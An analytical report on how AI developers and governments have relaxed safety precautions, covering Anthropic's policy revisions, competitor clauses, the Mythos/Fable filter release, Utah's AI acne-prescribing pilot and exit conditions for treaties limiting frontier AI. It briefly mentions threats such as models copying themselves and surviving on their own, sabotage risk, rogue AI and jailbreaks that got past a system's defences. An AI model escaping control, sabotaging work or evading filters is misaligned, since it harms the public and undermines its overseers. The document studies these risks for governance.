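In 2026 AISI found that two leading free models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this does not show whether free models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

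Restricting a model is still useful even if free models match it within a few months. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, a public model at Mythos Preview's level would cause $18 billion more harm a year than one that always failed The Last Ones. If free models were at the lower level and took four to seven months to catch up, restricting the better model would prevent about $6 billion to $10.5 billion of harm. Defenders could also use that time to find and repair flaws if they had access to the restricted model.

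If each company compares its new model only with the best free one, every release may look almost harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases in a row that each added 10 percent would multiply the risk by 2.6. OpenAI avoids this problem in its lower threshold for biological risk by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like this shows how much risk AI has added overall. To decide whether its safeguard is worth keeping, a company needs to compare its model with today's free ones, which shows how much harm the safeguard can still prevent. But it should also publish the comparison with the fixed baseline, so that the public can see how much risk remains after the safeguard is gone.

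## Which AI precautions have been relaxed, and on what grounds?

AI companies and governments have loosened several precautions since 2019, but seldom because they had found the danger smaller than feared. More often they argued that another safeguard now served the same purpose, that a rule was unworkable, or that competitors had not adopted it. The best evidence about the danger itself comes from the oldest case.

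### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI released the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

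Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, let outside researchers study the larger versions, and considered how soon others would build something similar. In November it reported four main findings:

- People in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.
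- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.
- The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The survey is good evidence for the last release because it measured something close to the feared harm. The full model scored 0.19 points higher on credibility than the August version, a smaller gain than the 0.65 points added by the previous step. But the survey showed only that the full model was little worse than the August version, which OpenAI had already released.

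The lack of observed misuse is much weaker evidence. The full model was not public during those nine months, and readers fooled by a fake article don't complain about it. The detector would not have helped much. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and 1 percent of posts were machine-written, about five in six of the posts it flagged would be by people.

In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, and other groups then released larger ones. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give others an example of a complete staged release, a reason unrelated to the size of the hazard. Critics complained that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and kept academics from checking its claims. They were right that by November the precaution gave very little protection, though OpenAI could not have known in February how quickly others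 would catch up.

### Early changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. It linked dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security to keep criminals from stealing the model.

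Anthropic loosened parts of this policy well before the large revision of 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It disclosed that it had recently missed the old deadline by three days, and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first chosen, was dangerous enough to require them.

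In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the model's weights. It reasoned that a weapon-maker was more likely to get help by tricking the public model than by stealing it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. This argument that the hazard is small is plausible, but Anthropic published no measurement to support it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 revision, wrote that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may also be true, but it is a reason about feasibility and doesn't show that the change was safe.

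### What changed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became too capable for the security in place, the company would pause the training. Version 3.0, which replaced Version 2.2 on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

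Two researchers at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, compared the versions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, list these other changes:

- Security strong enough to stop theft by governments, known as RAND Security Level 4, became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do alone.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the list of risks, and so did a reference to hacking. Anthropic gave no explanation.
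- Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.
- It began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, with its reasons for going ahead, and a list of non-binding safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Anthropic loosened its promises about what it would do as models became more dangerous, but it removed no safeguard that was already working. The change matters because those promises were meant for the most dangerous models.

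The unexplained removals are the hardest to defend. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that radiological and nuclear risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, it had a reason based on the hazard and could have published it. On hacking, Anthropic had only promised to keep studying the risk. But in April, less than ten weeks after deleting that promise, it withheld a new model from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

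Anthropic also changed a threshold that its models were approaching. The old policy required a written case for safety once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

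NASA also raised its limit for O-ring damage as the damage grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for a year and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. But a company that moves a threshold as its models approach it should show that the old threshold was in the wrong place.

### Anthropic's reasons

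Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it did not claim that the risk had fallen. Longer studies had not shown that the risk was high either, and newer models came out before the studies finished. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone.

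Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a fuller account. He attributes the change mainly to flaws in the old design, and makes three main arguments:

- **The strongest safeguards were out of reach.** Anthropic's leaders thought models might cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect them from governments by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.
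- **The penalty distorted the assessment.** Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not dangerous, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.
- **A pause might not persuade anyone.** There could be a long period when a company cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince others that it is dangerous. If Anthropic stopped during that period, he expects that it would look alarmist and its competitors would benefit.

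The last argument shows how far the burden of proof moved. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Uncertainty therefore led to more protection, as when Anthropic activated ASL-3. The new policy no longer commits the company to stop when it is uncertain about the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic still recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at that point, but it does not commit to doing so alone.

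The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which a careful company that paused would let careless ones set the pace. Karnofsky doubts that the race is a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, offering to pause when others do will achieve little. The policy also acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which one company stops and the rest carry on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore relaxed its promise because of what it expected competitors to do, without showing that they had done it.

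### Is an honest weaker promise better?

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to support it on balance. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and pause, keep it and use an exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

There are good reasons to drop a promise that nobody intends to keep. Such a promise misleads governments, which may think they don't need to act, and gives staff a reason to play down bad test results, as Karnofsky described. A company is more likely to report a high risk if it doesn't have to shut down as a result.

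But the argument depends on how likely the company was to keep its word. When Anthropic dropped the promise, the public lost little if that chance was 5 percent, but a great deal if it was 50 percent. Outsiders cannot check this, and the people who call the promise unrealistic are the ones who would have had to keep it. Even if a company might break a promise, doing so would be embarrassing. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build much stronger defences against misuse than it otherwise would have, though he thinks this worked because the goal was achievable.

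Many people had also taken the promise literally. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would "easily" discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

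A fourth option was to replace the old promise with smaller ones that Anthropic could certainly keep. The company did some of this by promising to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level had strong safeguards and Anthropic did not. Williams and Freund wanted more, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals and a board vote before the release of very capable models. They also point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for it.

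Honesty is a good reason for a company to tell the public that it will probably not pause. An honest company would also have to say that its honesty is not evidence that going ahead is safe.

### Lowering safeguards because competitors have

Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards but already let the company lower them in response to competitors. In 2023 this exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic instead begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

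OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes its terms. OpenAI may reduce its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

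By October 2025, thirteen organisations had safety frameworks, and at least six of those frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. Google DeepMind had written in February that its use of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them. In September it removed that sentence but kept a narrower version, which says it may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

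This is an argument from marginal risk, and it works only if the company knows that the other model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know this, since Anthropic was unsure whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold at release. A competitor may also keep some of its safeguards secret.

The total risk can rise even with perfect information. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using unsafe models, so a second careless company adds to the damage done by the first. People can also combine two models to do something neither could do alone.

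OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is a weak limit. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and the other developer's stops 50 percent. OpenAI could weaken its filter to 60 percent and still be more protective, but 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through. Only its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would prevent this, and OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful. Williams and colleagues note that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

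### The July 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that leading AI companies had backed away from safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology.

Seven outside experts who reviewed nine companies for the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. The institute collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic ranked first with a C+.

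Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on AI, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which received an F, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, which depend on how each reviewer weighs the indicators. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. That comparison can show only that companies promised less, not whether their models had become more or less safe.

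### From Claude Mythos to Claude Fable

Anthropic's release of its strongest hacking model is a clearer example of replacing one safeguard with another. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. Anthropic gave access first to a small group of partners and later to more organisations. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts the number at about 150, while TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* says several hundred.

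On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The danger had not shrunk, since Fable 5 was more capable than anything Anthropic had released before. The company relied on new protections:

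- Filters restrict requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, among other subjects.
- Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests, according to VKTR.
- A version without the filters, Claude Mythos 5, is available only to approved organisations.

AWS (2026), which sells access to both Fable and Mythos 5, describes Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety filters. Someone who got past Fable's filters would therefore have much of what Anthropic was withholding. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic described the precautions in a long technical document and acknowledged that they were not perfect.

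This was a reasonable kind of argument, and widening access in steps gave Anthropic a chance to learn from each group of users. But approved companies have little reason to attack the filters, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that moving a model like Mythos Preview from approved users to the public with filters would increase the added harm more than a hundredfold. Fable's filters may be much better than the ones they assumed, but showing that would require evidence about Fable's filters themselves.

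Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order shows that a government may overrule a company's judgement that its replacement safeguards are good enough, though it does not prove that the filters had failed.

Outside testing could help settle this, but Anthropic's use of it has been uneven. Kelly (2026) reported in September that the company had left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute did test an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, according to its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

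### The European Union's postponement

In July 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. These duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to begin in August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

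The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards for compliance were late. Civil-society groups objected that people would go unprotected while companies kept using the systems. Both had a point, since companies can't easily follow a rule when nobody has settled what it requires, and the people these systems reject for jobs and loans weren't responsible for the late standards.

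The postponement falls between relaxing a precaution and declining to add one, because the law was in force but the duties had not begun. The duties were postponed because the rules were not ready. The Commission did not argue that hiring or credit systems had turned out to be less harmful than legislators thought.

### How many changes rested on evidence of lower risk?

| Change | Main ground | Evidence that the hazard was smaller |
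|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2, 2019 | Smaller hazard; others had similar models | Survey of credibility; no misuse seen |
| Anthropic drops self-copying as a trigger, 2024 | Smaller hazard | A revised judgement |
| Anthropic tests less often, 2024 | The old rule cost more than it was worth | None |
| OpenAI allows for competitors' conduct, 2025 | Others do not follow the precaution | None |
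| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, 2025 | Smaller hazard | Reasoning about likely attacks |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise and makes stronger security a recommendation, 2026 | Others may not follow; too costly alone | None; it could no longer argue strongly that biological risk was low |
| Anthropic removes radiological and nuclear risks, 2026 | None given | None published |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 2026 | Another protection does the work | None; the model was more capable |
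| The EU delays high-risk duties, 2026 | The rules were not ready to apply | None |

Three of the nine changes rested on a claim that the hazard was smaller, and only GPT-2's release came with measurements. But those measurements mostly showed that the final stage of that release added little to the previous stage.

The other changes may have been reasonable. A good filter can replace restricted access, and a badly designed testing schedule can waste effort that would make people safer elsewhere. But relaxing a precaution because of cost or competition leaves the danger in place. Anthropic's new policy requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision to proceed that relies partly on comparison with competitors. This makes the board and the trust responsible for accepting the added risk, but the people exposed to it still have no say.

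## How can the conditions for ending a precaution be set in advance?

Anthropic stated in its 2023 policy which abilities would require stronger safeguards, but it also judged whether its models had those abilities and could rewrite the policy. Conditions for ending a precaution have the same problem. People have to write them before they know how the evidence will turn out, and by the time it arrives, some people will gain if the conditions are met and others may gain if they are not.

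### Expiry dates

The simplest exit condition is a date on which the rule ends unless somebody renews it. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, and the deadline makes officials reconsider a rule that might otherwise continue through neglect, as the airline device rule did.

But an expiry date has no connection to the danger. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years, and the two countries extended it for another five two days before it was due to end. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, although the weapons are no less dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also points out that companies that expect a limit on AI to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure.

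Officials can also set an expiry date on an exemption from a precaution instead of on the precaution itself. Utah did this in 2026 when it let an AI system prescribe acne treatments. The waiver lasts twelve months, and the ordinary licensing rules return unless the state and the company extend it. This approach guards against relaxing a precaution too early, whereas an expiry date on the precaution guards against keeping it too long. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, an expiring exemption is safer because the precaution returns if no one acts.

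### Performance thresholds

Another design ends the precaution when a measurement reaches a stated level, as with the FAA's limits on engine shutdowns. Companies then know what they have to achieve, but they will work to reach that level whether or not doing so reduces the danger.

Suppose a company is allowed to stop human review of an AI system once reviewers agree with 95 percent of its decisions. They agree with 99 percent in easy cases and 70 percent in hard ones, and easy cases make up 80 percent of the total. Overall agreement is 93.2 percent, so the system fails. If the company recruits fewer difficult customers, so that hard cases fall to 10 percent of the total, agreement rises to 96.1 percent and the system passes. The system hasn't improved, and the share of hard cases can rise again after review ends.

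A company can also meet a condition honestly and still be unsafe. Finke describes a test of an AI system's defences in which testers looked for a way to get harmful answers in all ten test cases. After about 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

People who want to keep a restriction can also manipulate the condition for ending it. If a limit on AI ends only after a period without accidents, someone who wants the limit to stay could cause an accident.

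Officials can make a threshold harder to game by deciding in advance which cases count, keeping some tests secret and measuring several things linked to the harm. They can also let a judge reject a result that meets the threshold's wording but not its purpose. Developers then cannot be sure that passing the tests will be enough. That uncertainty is reasonable when the possible harm is large, but probably not when it is small.

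### Expert approval and conditions written later

A panel of experts can notice when a company has met the wording of a condition but not its purpose, though someone still has to decide what to ask the panel. Finke considers asking how likely a catastrophe is over the next 25 years, with and without a limit on AI. Governments might not accept the answer, because they may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. The panel could instead judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. These solutions may be harder to judge than a mathematical proof, because researchers may disagree about whether a safety method works well enough.

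If nobody yet knows what the condition should be, governments can agree to write it later. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed countries to research on the ozone layer without binding them to cut harmful emissions, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Those countries postponed the restriction itself, whereas governments that restrict a technology immediately and postpone the exit condition risk making the restriction permanent if they never write the condition. NIH's 1976 rules froze partly because they had no clear procedure for revision.

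Writing the condition before the tests also has an advantage, because companies do not know whether a strict standard would help or hurt them until they see their own scores. Governments that cannot write the condition at the start should at least settle who will write it, by when, and what happens if they miss the deadline.

### Triggers that restore the precaution

A restoring trigger is a finding that brings a precaution back, such as an accident rate above a stated level. It allows officials to relax a rule on weaker evidence because they can correct a mistake. This works only if the warning comes before serious harm, somebody has the staff and legal power to respond, and the old rule would still protect people.

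The last requirement is a problem for limits on training AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments must halt training before it produces a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control the model's use. If governments raised a limit, found the new models dangerous and lowered it again, the models would still exist.

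People can also ignore a trigger. NASA waived its own constraint on Shuttle launches six times in a row. The precaution should therefore return automatically, and anyone who wants to carry on without it should have to justify that publicly.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a set of preapproved creams and other topical treatments. Normally only a licensed professional may prescribe treatments.

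The pilot loosens physicians' oversight in three stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, reports instead that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and that physicians check a monthly sample of 10 percent in the last.

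By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error rule out an error rate above about 3 percent, and 500 rule out one above about 0.6 percent. But to move to the pilot's next stage, Nolla needs only 95 percent agreement with physicians, plus no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10 percent.

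With only 100 cases, the agreement test can pass a system that should fail or fail one that should pass. If physicians disagreed with 8 percent of a system's recommendations, it would still pass about 18 percent of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in earlier cases, but a system with 96 percent agreement would fail about 21 percent of the time. These error rates are tolerable for acne creams because many disagreements will be about which of two mild treatments to try.

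#### Would the reviewers notice?

The upper bounds of 3 and 0.6 percent are valid only if physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the bounds double to 6 and 1.2 percent. A physician who sees the same photographs and patient answers as the AI will probably miss whatever those leave out, and one who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it. A second reviewer with the same information would have some of the same weaknesses. Utah could measure how often physicians miss errors by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the cases they review and making sure none reach a patient. It could also have physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

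During the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, so a lack of injuries is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Patients don't rely on the AI alone until the second stage.

#### Rare harms and later checks

Five hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare harm. If a treatment seriously injured one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95 percent chance that none of the 500 was injured, but about ten patients would be injured if the service grew to 100,000. The second stage may also last only eight weeks, so harms that take longer to appear could go unnoticed.

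The requirement of no serious adverse events could also delay a safe system. If one patient in 1,000 became seriously ill for unrelated reasons during the pilot, a pilot with 500 patients would have a 39 percent chance of at least one such illness. Someone would have to decide whether the illness counted against the system, and the company would have a stake in that decision.

Sampling works better for common errors. Suppose the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong. A 10 percent sample would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time, but it would miss every error three months in a row only about 4 percent of the time. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a clinician.

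Utah's earlier pilot of AI prescription renewals, run by the company Doctronic, covers more serious conditions, including diabetes and depression. Its stages are also larger, with 250 patients reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If neither stage turned up a problem, the upper bounds would be 1.2 and 0.3 percent. After about three months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse that ordinary patients might never have exposed.

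Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in AI for urinary infections and flu, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A good record of treating acne in adults would be weak evidence for those uses, so each should start again with full review.

### An international limit on frontier AI

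Nolla can test its system on 100 patients because a mistake would hurt few people, but governments considering a limit on the most advanced AI cannot run a small trial of the disaster they fear. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap.

He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that they mostly specify how a country may leave, and that none sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing terrorism and the end of the Soviet Union. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. One likely reason treaties lack criteria for ending them is that countries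 can agree on a restriction without agreeing on why they want it, but would have to agree on the reasons to decide when it should end.

Finke proposes four tests for a condition:

- **Accuracy:** it should be met only when the risks have really been dealt with, even if companies or their opponents try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** countries should be able to tell whether it has been met.
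- **Sovereignty:** a country should have a plausible way out if its own view of the risk changes.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades the options as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
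| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

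Finke gives a high grade for accuracy only to progress in preparedness, but he does not recommend a specific way to measure it. His medium grade for a period without incidents seems generous, since he doubts that safe use of today's models would show that stronger ones were safe.

#### Finke's five-year term

Finke recommends combining several of these designs. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the countries could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

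The weak point is that the countries may not agree. A government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for it to expire. Even without bad faith, unanimity is hard to reach. If each of NATO's 32 members and China had an independent 98 percent chance of accepting a set of conditions, all 33 would accept them only 51 percent of the time. Finke suggests that a smaller group of countries could decide instead.

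Keeping the cap during a deadlock would be safer, but a government that wanted a permanent limit could then preserve it by blocking agreement, and fewer countries might sign. If the feared loss is extinction, keeping the cap is the better default, because a country that strongly objected could still use the withdrawal clause.

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A four-month period should let members stay ahead of an outsider that started building one, but it would leave the remaining members little time to respond to a withdrawal. By comparison, countries leaving the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had to give two years' notice.

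A fixed cap would also become less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, the same cap would allow models as capable as those that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. They therefore propose restricting some AI research as well as training.

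#### Conditions without a date

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). They would keep the restrictions until the danger had passed, possibly for decades, because they think five years might not be enough. They suggest these conditions for lifting them:

- researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, have solved such problems successfully for years;
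- there is an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

These conditions are more directly tied to the danger than a date is, but much harder to judge. Someone would have to decide whose views count toward the consensus and how many people can dissent. The track record would also come only from models the agreement allows, and methods that work on those might fail on stronger ones. Raising the cap in small steps, as Finke envisages, would let researchers check their methods on slightly stronger models. That would help if abilities grew smoothly, but a sudden jump could make even a small step dangerous.

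The signatories of a 2025 public statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, want superintelligence banned until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." Public buy-in can make a decision to lift the ban legitimate, but it is not evidence that the danger has fallen.

### Limits with no exit

Some people think AI above a certain level should never be built, a view Finke attributes to Anthony Aguirre. An agreement based on this view would have no exit condition, but it could still end, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets countries end any treaty if they all consent.

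If people limit AI because they do not know how risky it is, the limit should be able to end if they find out that the risk is small. The best argument against setting the condition for ending it in advance is that developers could then work towards a test that misses the real danger. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and few people would want one, but it bans weapons that are known to be harmful and that nobody expects to become safe.

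Whether a permanent limit makes sense therefore depends on the objection to the technology. Research could eventually answer the objection that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Better safety methods would not answer the objection that no company or government should have so much power, and people who hold that objection should argue openly for a permanent ban.

### Who should judge?

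AI developers would profit from relaxing a precaution, so they should not decide whether the conditions for relaxing it have been met. Others may profit from keeping a restriction. If new training were capped, a company that had already trained a stronger model could keep using it, while newcomers could not catch up. Doctors might lose work to AI prescribing, and John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. He may be right, but his claim should be tested as carefully as the developers' claims because he also has an interest in the outcome.

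Utah must approve each new stage, but it relies heavily on information from Nolla, which submits monthly reports on the number of patients and their outcomes. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring its own activities, though it may share data with outside auditors vetted by the state. Nolla also cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives it a reason to find mistakes early. The office's aims include protecting the public and fostering innovation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and it cannot grant a waiver without the agency that regulates the industry.

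A better arrangement would keep the company responsible for producing evidence but let the state choose the auditors, the reviewing physicians and the cases they check. Nolla could pay the state a fixed fee, so that no reviewer's income depended on the result. Critics should be able to submit cases they expect the system to get wrong. The judges should publish their reasons and have a deadline. Without a deadline, they could keep a restriction in place by not answering.

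For an international limit, rival governments could check each other's evidence. If American and Chinese experts separately tested a safety method and both found that it worked, the two findings together would be more convincing than either country's finding alone. But both countries have AI companies that would benefit from relaxing the limit. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by a council on which only these two countries would initially have seats. If the same council decided when to lift the limit, the rest of the world would share the risk without having a vote.
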